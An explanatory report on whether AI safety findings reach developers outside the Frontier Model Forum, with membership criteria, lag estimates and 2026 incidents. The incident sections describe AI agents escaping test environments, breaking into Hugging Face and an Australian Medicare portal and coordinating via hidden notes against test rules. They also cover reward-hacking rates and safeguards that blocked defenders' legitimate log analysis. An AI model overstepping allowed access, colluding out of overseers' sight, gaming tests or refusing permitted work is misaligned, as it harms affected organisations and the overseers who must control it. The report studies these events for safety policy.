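# Whether AI safety warnings reach open-weight developers and labs outside the industry's safety bodies

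## The industry's safety bodies and the developers outside them

An AI safety warning is a finding about a dangerous capability, behaviour, flaw or incident that would give another developer reason to change what it does. A company might discover in testing that its newest model can write working attacks on a web browser, or that one simple trick gets past the safeguards of many models on the market. Six large American companies have a private channel for sharing such findings with each other. Most people who develop AI models work elsewhere, and many of them download an existing model and modify it rather than train one from scratch. It is much less clear how warnings reach developers outside these companies.

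### Open weights, closed weights and derivatives

The models behind services such as ChatGPT consist largely of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, at great expense, and they determine how the model responds to a user. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model through their own service or a licensed host. These models are called closed. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that this term overstates the transparency of most releases. The developer usually withholds the training data or the full code, so users can alter the model but can't rebuild it.

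Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, for example to draft contracts or write in Welsh. Fine-tuning takes very little money or effort compared with the original training. The result is called a derivative, as are models made by merging released models or by compressing one to run on a smaller computer. Companies and hobbyists post their models on hubs, sites that store the files with whatever documentation the maker wrote. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, and ModelScope is a Chinese one. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count, and among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. The label "open-weight model" therefore covers both small experiments and systems close to the best in the world.

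The practice of modifying other people's large models took off after a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a language model whose weights it planned to share only with researchers and officials who applied. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), somebody leaked the weights within about a week, Meta tried for a while to get the copies taken down, and in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Many variants of Llama followed, and by 2024 Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads. The takedown attempt failed because nobody can recall weights that are already on other people's disks, whereas a company that runs a closed model can repair it for every user by changing it on its own servers.

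### The Frontier Model Forum and its planned neighbour

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as a non-profit to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised to use their expertise to "benefit the entire AI ecosystem", a wider group than the Forum's members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

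Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. The Forum says its main concern is large-scale risk to public safety, namely advanced cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not lobby. Some of its output is open to anyone. Its *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as security practices for AI agents and thresholds for biological risk. Other information goes only to members, under a voluntary sharing agreement that all of them have joined.

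In mid-2026 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed them in his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list had probably not changed by December, though the evidence for that is thinner. The Forum had announced no new member by the end of July. Later in the year it published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, and took public comments until 21 December. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes statements from officials at five of the six members. It has none from Meta, but that is weak evidence and doesn't show that Meta had left.

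Another industry body may soon operate alongside the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies wanted to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms police themselves.

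A group of AI companies has also signed an accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended when officials met the signatories on 3 December. SpaceX and Nvidia are not members of the Forum. The commitments CNA lists concern each company's oversight of itself: an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal controls and a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027. None of them requires a company to share its findings with other developers.

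### Four kinds of outsider

An outsider is a developer that is not a member of the safety body under discussion, for now the Forum. Membership requires both the ability to build frontier models and a record of safety work, so most of the world's developers are outsiders, though some are more cut off than others.

The most prominent developers outside the safety bodies train strong models of their own and release the weights. They include the French lab Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, which also makes phones. Their researchers can read published papers and the Forum's public briefs. They can also learn of a problem when someone else tests a finished model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models for dangerous capabilities, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly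 tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither. This warning was public, so Moonshot could read it.

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, also runs new releases through its own benchmarks and posts the scores in a public table, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports by late November 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of runs. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, more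 often than the 50.9% of xAI's Grok 4.7, so Forum membership does not by itself ensure that a model behaves well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't leak into training data. This is reasonable, but a lab that wants to reproduce a bad score probably has to ask Gray Swan for help or write its own test.

xAI, the maker of Grok, is the clearest example of a closed lab that is also an outsider. It has never been on the Forum's list. (SpaceX now owns it, and by October 2026 its website used the name SpaceXSI.) But it is much better connected than most outsiders. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to its frontier models, so government testers can tell it about a flaw before release. SpaceX attended the December meeting on the White House accord. xAI also belongs to an industry coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, if *xAI Joins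 Open Secure AI Alliance*, a post on the blog of the shop Basenor, is right. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) covered the coalition's launch in July. However, xAI lacks access to the Forum members' private channel, and an agreement to test Grok does not give it whatever Anthropic or OpenAI tell each other there about their own models.

Startups that build products on another company's closed model have a supplier who knows who they are. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) describes a programme that gives partners training, tools and support for building on Grok. More than 130 companies took part in its early phase. Such a supplier can fix some flaws centrally and write to its partners about the rest. A startup that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines may have no relationship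 with the developer, so it depends on the model's documentation and on public tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, had such firms in mind when he told reporters that anyone hosting a model themselves needs to know it behaves reasonably by default. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages open-weight developers to document their models clearly and to tell downstream users about the risks.

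Individual fine-tuners, such as a student adapting a model for a thesis or a hobbyist who posts a new derivative every few weeks, have the least information about safety problems. There seems to be no good published account of how they hear about such problems. Presumably they read the model's page on the hub, the discussion underneath it and social media. They can also create safety problems without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through small, apparently harmless changes, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the weakening. These fine-tuners most need warnings about their own derivatives, which quite possibly nobody else has tested.

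Several Forum members have released open-weight models, including Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). Björkegren's sample of 47 major releases from labs inside and outside the Forum contains 23 open and 24 closed releases. A finding that circulates inside the Forum can therefore reach developers who are about to publish weights, but it will not necessarily reach people who have already downloaded them. A warning to Google helps an independent developer fine-tuning Gemma only if Google passes it on.

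### How far behind the leaders the open models are

Two organisations have tried to measure how far outsiders are behind the leading developers, and both estimate the gap in months. If it were many years, warning outsiders would not be urgent, because the leaders would find the dangers first and have plenty of time to publish them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but a one-month difference is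 too small to safely conclude that the gap is growing.

In July 2026 AISI reported on a narrower measure, covering only cyber skills, which it tests with specific hacking tasks and simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI worries that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

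These numbers may understate how far the followers are behind. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Crudely applying that factor to Epoch's figure would give a gap of seven or eight months. The post also notes that testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, which may degrade the models and make the gap look larger than it is. A model can also match the leaders on one set of tasks and still fall short on harder ones. To test offensive cyber work, the two institutes used 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine and measured how far each model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

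On AISI's figures, a cyber capability that appears in a closed model in January could be in a freely downloadable model between May and August. These estimates cover only the best open-weight models, so they don't show when a smaller lab like Mistral would reach the same capability. They also measure ability, so they can't be used to predict when a flaw such as reward hacking will appear in a trailing lab's model, which may already have it.

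A follower can also gain a capability without running the tests that alerted the leader to it. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards. He was speaking for companies that have a commercial interest in the complaint, since they accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. The technical point still matters for warnings because a lab that distils a model can acquire a dangerous ability it never set out to train and has not thought to look for.

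## What it takes for a warning to reach a developer

Someone who has already run into a danger could tell the labs a few months behind, but a warning can get lost in several ways. Suppose testers at a large American company notice that a new model tries to get out of its test environment when a task is too hard. A small lab abroad is training a similar model. The finding reaches the small lab, in any useful sense, only if all of these things happen:

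1. Someone at the company recognises the behaviour as a danger and records it.
2. The people responsible, often managers and lawyers, clear the finding for sharing outside the company.
3. Someone sends it to this particular lab, or publishes it where the lab will look.
4. The right person at the lab reads it and finds enough detail to use.
5. It applies to the lab's own model or way of working.
6. The lab changes something as a result.

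The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes two ways a sharing scheme can go wrong. Participants may receive "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priorities or clear relevance to their decisions. Or the people who most need a finding may never get it, because nobody is responsible for receiving or acting on it.

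Whether a finding applies to the lab depends on the lab's system, so nobody is at fault when it doesn't. Relevance is still on the list because irrelevant messages waste the reader's time and probably make the next message easier to ignore.

### Why the weakest step matters most

There seem to be no published measurements of how often AI warnings pass each step, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Say that each step succeeds 80% of the time, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26%. Roughly three in four warnings get lost, although no part of the process works badly. (Counting only the findings that do apply to the lab removes one step and gives about 33%.)

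Now say that the small lab is on nobody's mailing list, so the chance that anyone sends it the finding is only 10%. With the other five steps still at 80%, the total falls to 0.1 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%. Some repairs help far more than others:

| Repair | Chance that the warning gets all the way through |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Raise one of the other steps from 80% to 100% | 4.1% |
| Raise sending from 10% to 20% | 6.6% |
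| Raise all five other steps to 100% | 10% |
| Raise sending from 10% to 80% | 26% |

Doubling the chance that a warning is sent, from 10% to 20%, does more than perfecting any other single step. Perfecting all five other steps would raise the overall chance only to 10%, because it can't exceed the chance at the weakest step. Clearer writing and faster legal review would therefore do very little for a lab that nobody writes to. By the same calculation, if a lab already gets plenty of warnings but ignores nine out of ten, improving its response would help more than adding it to more mailing lists, which would do almost nothing.

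In practice, the steps aren't independent. Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, but improving one step can make another less likely to succeed. For example, lawyers may clear a finding sooner if engineers remove the technical detail, but the recipient then has less to work from.

A finding can also travel by two routes, such as a private message and a public post. If clearance, sending and receipt each have an 80% chance of success, independently on each route, the chance that at least one route delivers is about 76%, compared with 51% for a single route. The overall chance rises from 26% to 39%. The gain is limited because both routes depend on someone recognising the danger and on the same lab responding.

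This calculation also ignores time. A warning can pass every step and still arrive after the lab has released its model.

### The argument for worrying about outsiders

The worry about developers outside the safety bodies rests on four premises:

1. Members meet new dangers before anyone else does.
2. Outsiders reach the same capability, or run into the same problem, before the finding is public.
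3. No other channel tells them about it in the meantime.
4. They would have acted on it if they had known.

Private sharing among members harmed the outsider only if all four premises are true of the finding. If they are, a message could have prevented harm and nobody sent it. The premises can easily hold for one finding and fail for the next, so the argument needs checking case by case.

Warnings about flaws in testing are more urgent than warnings about new capabilities. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking skills, so a company that finds a new hacking ability in its model could take three months to publish and still warn most followers in time. But a trailing lab may already be making the same testing mistakes as the leaders, so any delay in publishing could let those mistakes continue.

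Members also seem more likely to be the first to discover dangerous capabilities than the first to learn of incidents in the outside world. The leading companies train the most capable models, but the victim of an incident may well notice it before the developer does.

### Four incidents in 2026

In 2026 several companies found that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Four cases have enough published dates to compare.

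In July, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. Hugging Face published an account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI later published its own in a technical report. A month before the break-in, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

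The other two cases come from tests that the contractor Irregular ran for AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three companies, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

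| Systems entered | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; learned on 20 July whose agents they were | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June, or 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | OpenAI's email came on 10 September; staff read it on 11 September | 24 September |
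| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | The earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July for two of them; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google's model) | May | Late July, going by Irregular's account | No date published | 18 September |

Most of these delays came before anyone tried to send a warning. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. After identifying its incidents, Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations and three more to publish.

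### Who found out first

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and contained it. Its staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but they didn't know whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July about login credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, so the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies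 say* points out.

So a company outside the Forum knew about the attack before the Forum member whose agents had carried it out. But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks, so this isn't a clean counterexample. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board on 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response hadn't yet understood what the agents' messages to each other meant.

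One warning from this period did reach a developer quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software that had allowed it. Software companies have long reported such flaws to whoever maintains the product, so OpenAI's staff recognised what they had found and knew whom to tell. They seem to have had no comparable routine for agents that pass each other notes and work together against the rules of a test. OpenAI now plans one, with set triggers for escalating such behaviour. It also estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

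In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines had a live internet connection, and the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything either. Automated security systems at PyPI, the public registry for Python code, did remove a malicious software package that Claude had uploaded, but it was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic learned of all this only by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

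These cases weaken the first premise of the worry but don't refute it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. Outsiders didn't have the model and couldn't have studied its behavior beforehand, so in that respect OpenAI, a Forum member, did meet the danger first. But OpenAI's own responders hadn't understood the pattern, and nobody had checked Anthropic's test runs, so neither company could have warned anyone, and giving more developers a seat in the Forum would have made no difference in May or June.

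A warning also went in the opposite direction, from an outsider to the companies that sell closed models. Hugging Face found a weakness in these models because it was under attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. It then published an account of the problem and said it was passing the feedback to the providers.

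### How the Australian government heard

The Medicare emails are the most detailed published record of a warning's progress. They are only a partial guide, because the recipient was a government agency rather than an AI developer, but they show which steps took the time.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only during a review of past model activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its security team had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, but the company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another four weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a small website that draws on OpenAI's own statement, says the company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then provide a detailed account. OpenAI has since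 accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI eventually sent the warning to an email address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The message itself seems to have been adequate, since it described what OpenAI's model had been able to do and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. By 15 September the agency's testers had confirmed the flaw, and that evening the agency took the portal offline. According to Information Age's timeline, the agency accounted for about five days of a delay that lasted nearly three months. For most of the remaining time, OpenAI first did not know about the problem, and then knew but had not yet told the agency.

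The news also spread slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. An adviser had suggested contacting the institute partly because people would later ask when it was told. The agency's security chief had also written that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. This is understandable while an agency is still checking its systems. But it means the victim, as well as the developer, may want to keep a finding private, and other AI developers learn nothing in the meantime.

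The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI's review found no sign of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected more to the delay than to the impact, and said he had been deeply disappointed by it.

### Whether the companies warned one another

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement about the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It describes the review as a response to that statement and mentions no private notice from OpenAI or the Forum. Anthropic, a Forum member, therefore seems to have acted on a post that any developer could have read at the same time. When Anthropic published its own disclosure a week later, it encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

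Anthropic could do this with little technical information because it only had to search its own logs for models reaching the internet. Other recipients needed more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports calls within the industry for a fuller explanation a few days after the first statement. OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on 5 August and released its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the original disclosure. Developers therefore had enough information to start checking for similar incidents in July, but those who wanted to redesign their test environments had to wait until August for the full account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, also on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its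 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so other developers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the signals its staff missed in May and June.

The public record contains almost nothing about private warnings between companies, and the published accounts of these incidents don't show whether any Forum member used its channel to warn the others. In describing its initial response, OpenAI named Hugging Face, JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike and the two research organisations, but no rival AI company. The Forum's sharing agreement, which members signed in March 2025, covers dangerous capabilities including offensive hacking and model autonomy, so it appears to cover agents that break out of a test. It less clearly covers a badly configured test machine at a contractor.

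The lack of evidence proves little, since members share information in confidence and might never mention it. In the Hugging Face case there was also hardly any time for a private warning, because OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and went public on 21 July. The Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides for a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The software company Red Hat complains that organisations have so far investigated AI security incidents internally and kept the lessons to themselves. Red Hat has a stake in this, because it helped draft the incident exchange described in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

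One warning clearly reached several AI companies through a contractor, Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that incidents at all four companies stemmed from Irregular's tests. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's discovery reached Google through Irregular within days, though Irregular may have had other information and no published account confirms the sequence. All four companies are Forum members. A lab that used another contractor or ran its own tests had no such contractor to notify it and would have depended on the public posts.

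Google kept its incidents quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular's notice and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that Gemini had stopped by itself each time, so the safety checks had worked and no announcement was needed. The practical harm to other developers was probably small, because Anthropic had already published a description of the same underlying fault on 30 July, and a lab that took that post seriously would have checked its test machines anyway. Google's silence did withhold some evidence about how models behave when a target turns out to be real. Anthropic had seen one model stop, one carry on, and one reason its way to the conclusion that the target was simulated. It warned against concluding much from three cases,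 so Google's three would have been useful additional evidence.

The Medicare finding better illustrates the concern about outsiders. The July attack, Anthropic's incidents and Google's all began in tests where a model's task was to hack something. The agent in Australia was researching medical spending, and it broke into the portal after failing to get the data another way. Any developer whose agents do ordinary research on the web therefore had reason to search its logs for the same behaviour, whether or not it ran hacking tests. OpenAI knew by 12 August, and the public found out on 24 September. Nothing published shows that any other AI developer, inside the Forum or outside it, heard about the case in those six weeks. Some may have guessed at the risk from the July disclosures, which had already shown that agents would go to great lengths to finish a task.

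## Who can join the safety bodies

If OpenAI had wanted to warn other developers privately about the Medicare intrusion, the Frontier Model Forum's channel would have reached only the five other members. A lab must join to receive such messages. The Forum's *Membership* page lists what a company must show and gives an email address for enquiries. The Forum had published this list by June 2025. When the reference site Longterm Wiki saved a copy in March 2026, the page still named the same six members and referred to three main criteria.

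### What the Forum asks for

The three criteria break down into five requirements:

1. **Ability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
2. **Published guidelines.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
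3. **Safety reviews.** It must show that it assesses safety throughout a model's life, and that an assessment can delay or suspend deployment.
4. **Outside research.** It must show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
5. **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

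None of these requirements mentions nationality or bars companies that release model weights. Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after it released Llama 2's weights for anyone to download, so releasing weights doesn't disqualify an applicant in practice either.

It is harder to tell how strictly the Forum applies the list, because the membership page doesn't state how much evidence is enough or who judges it. Members' representatives sit on the Forum's board, so existing members presumably have a say in whether a competitor gets in. Outsiders can check the second requirement because it calls for publication, but applicants could give the Forum much of the other evidence privately.

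### Whether an open-weight model counts as a frontier model

The first requirement depends on the definition of a frontier model, which the Forum has loosened since 2023. According to a copy of the launch text on Longterm Wiki, a frontier model originally had to exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, only a lab that had just surpassed all others had a frontier model. Members also had to both develop and deploy such models, but now either is enough.

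For membership, the Frontier Model Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use a range of conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it made the definition broad so that more organisations able to contribute can take part.

Under the definition, the bar on a given date is the best model that was already in wide use a year earlier. For an application in early June 2026, the relevant date is early June 2025. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's published text of its director's testimony to Congress, describes GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the leading frontier models of late spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 was also available by then and was probably stronger. An applicant doesn't have to beat GPT-5, because OpenAI didn't release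 it until August 2025.

If progress at the top is reasonably steady, a model clears the bar when it trails the leaders by less than 12 months. The available estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models all fall below that:

| Estimate | Months behind the best closed models | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | 4 | 8 |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
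| Epoch AI's average, roughly doubled to allow for weaker results on private benchmarks | 7 to 8 | 4 to 5 |
| Epoch AI's 8-point gap, read as the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | About 9 | About 3 |

The last row is a rough cross-check. If GPT-5.5 was close to the top of Epoch AI's index in May 2026, the best open-weight model was close to GPT-5, which was then nine months old. That lag is much longer than Epoch AI's average of four months, probably because progress is uneven. But GPT-5 came out after the cut-off and improved on OpenAI's earlier models, so a model at its level would still pass.

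Doubling the nine months would also give a failing result, but the case for doubling rests on private benchmarks, and the Forum's definition accepts conventional ones. The definition also accepts tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's figure in the table comes from two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both were better at hacking than any model a year old, unless the closed models they matched were no improvement on older ones.

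The Forum probably already knows that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Another witness, Cable, acknowledged this at the hearing where Meserole testified, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

Lack of capability therefore doesn't explain why the strongest open-weight labs are missing from the Forum. It may explain why weaker labs are missing, since these estimates cover only the best open-weight models. A lab whose best model is more than a year behind would fail the first requirement no matter how careful it was.

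### Four possible applicants

A company outside the Forum may have applied and been rejected, or may never have applied. It is hard to tell which, because the Forum doesn't seem to publish a list of applicants and a rejected company would have little reason to announce it. One can still ask which requirements a company would meet if it applied.

**Z.ai**, a large open-weight lab, meets the capability requirement with GLM-5.2, at least on hacking tests. A company outside the Forum could meet the second requirement. Fast Company Middle East's *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance* reports that G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, has published a framework with protocols for risk assessment, governance and external oversight. It isn't known whether the Forum would accept Z.ai's own policies, or whether a safety review at Z.ai could stop a release,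 which depends on what managers do when a review goes badly just before a launch.

The requirement on outside research is hard to apply to an open-weight lab. Anyone can test a downloadable model without the developer's help, so a published evaluation doesn't show that the developer supports evaluations. But releasing the weights gives independent researchers more freedom than any closed lab does. The Forum could reasonably count that in Z.ai's favour, though it hasn't published a view.

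Mistral would make a different kind of application. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Mistral and nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", committing to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes badly wrong. Google and Meta, both members of the Forum, had not signed, so Mistral can point to public commitments on testing that they haven't made. These are promises, however, and the Forum asks for evidence. Mistral might have difficulty showing that its models are capable enough, since the estimates above don't show how far behind the leaders it is.

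**xAI is a closed lab without a seat.** It sells frontier models at scale and gives American government testers early access to them, so it should meet the first requirement and part of the fourth. It has also signed the White House accord, whose signatories agree to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By signing, xAI more or less publicly acknowledged risks to public safety.

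The accord doesn't replace the Forum's requirements, though. A company can have the auditor and board committee that the accord calls for without giving either the power to delay a release. It isn't known whether xAI's own policies and reviews would satisfy the Forum, but the company can surely afford the fees. Of the four companies, xAI seems the most likely to be outside the Forum simply because it hasn't applied, but there is no public evidence of that either.

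Whether Hugging Face, a model hub, could meet the first requirement depends on whether distributing a model counts as deploying it. Hugging Face distributes other companies' frontier models on an enormous scale, but the people who download the files usually run them on their own machines. If distribution counts, Hugging Face could qualify on this point with models it didn't train. If it doesn't, the hub would probably fail. The third requirement is also a poor fit, because a hub can refuse or remove a model but can't review it throughout its life. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance, saying hundreds and hundreds of companies* (2026) lists Hugging Face and Mistral as members of another body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which also vets applicants.

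Suppose a ten-person startup fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to help accountants without damaging its general abilities. The result is a frontier model under the Forum's definition, because it is still a general-purpose model that outperforms every year-old model. The startup still couldn't join, because the first requirement is that a company have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and ten people with a few rented machines can't do that.

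The startup could write and publish safety guidelines in a few weeks, and ten people can agree that a bad test result will stop a launch. Supporting outside research and paying fees for three years would be much harder. The membership page doesn't list the fees, but Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, which gives some idea of its members' resources.

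| Requirement | Z.ai | xAI | Hugging Face | Ten-person startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to develop or deploy at scale | Probably passes | Probably passes | Depends on the meaning of "deploy" | Would fail |
| Acknowledged risks and published guidelines | Not known | Partly passes; the rest not known | Not known | Could pass |
| Reviews that can stop a release | Not known | Not known | Poor fit | Could pass |
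| Support for outside research | Not known | Partly passes; the rest not known | Not known | Would probably fail |
| Participation and three years of funding | Willingness not known | Could pay; willingness not known | Willingness not known | Would probably fail |
| Has it applied? | Not known | Not known | Not known | No reason to |

Only the startup clearly fails to qualify. Loosening the Forum's definition of a frontier model further would not help it, or Z.ai and xAI, which already meet the definition. An invitation might help those two more, if they wanted to join.

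### The case for strict entry

People who share warnings need to trust the people who receive them. Suppose a member finds a jailbreak that works on most models on the market, and each company it tells has a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking the method before there is a fix. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with thirty. At 45%, the member might well tell nobody, and the larger group would then be worse informed than the smaller one.

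Strict entry requirements also make participants more likely to be serious. A company that has to pay for three years and attend workshops probably has someone whose job includes reading the messages, as well as findings of its own to offer. Members may become less willing to share if half of them only listen.

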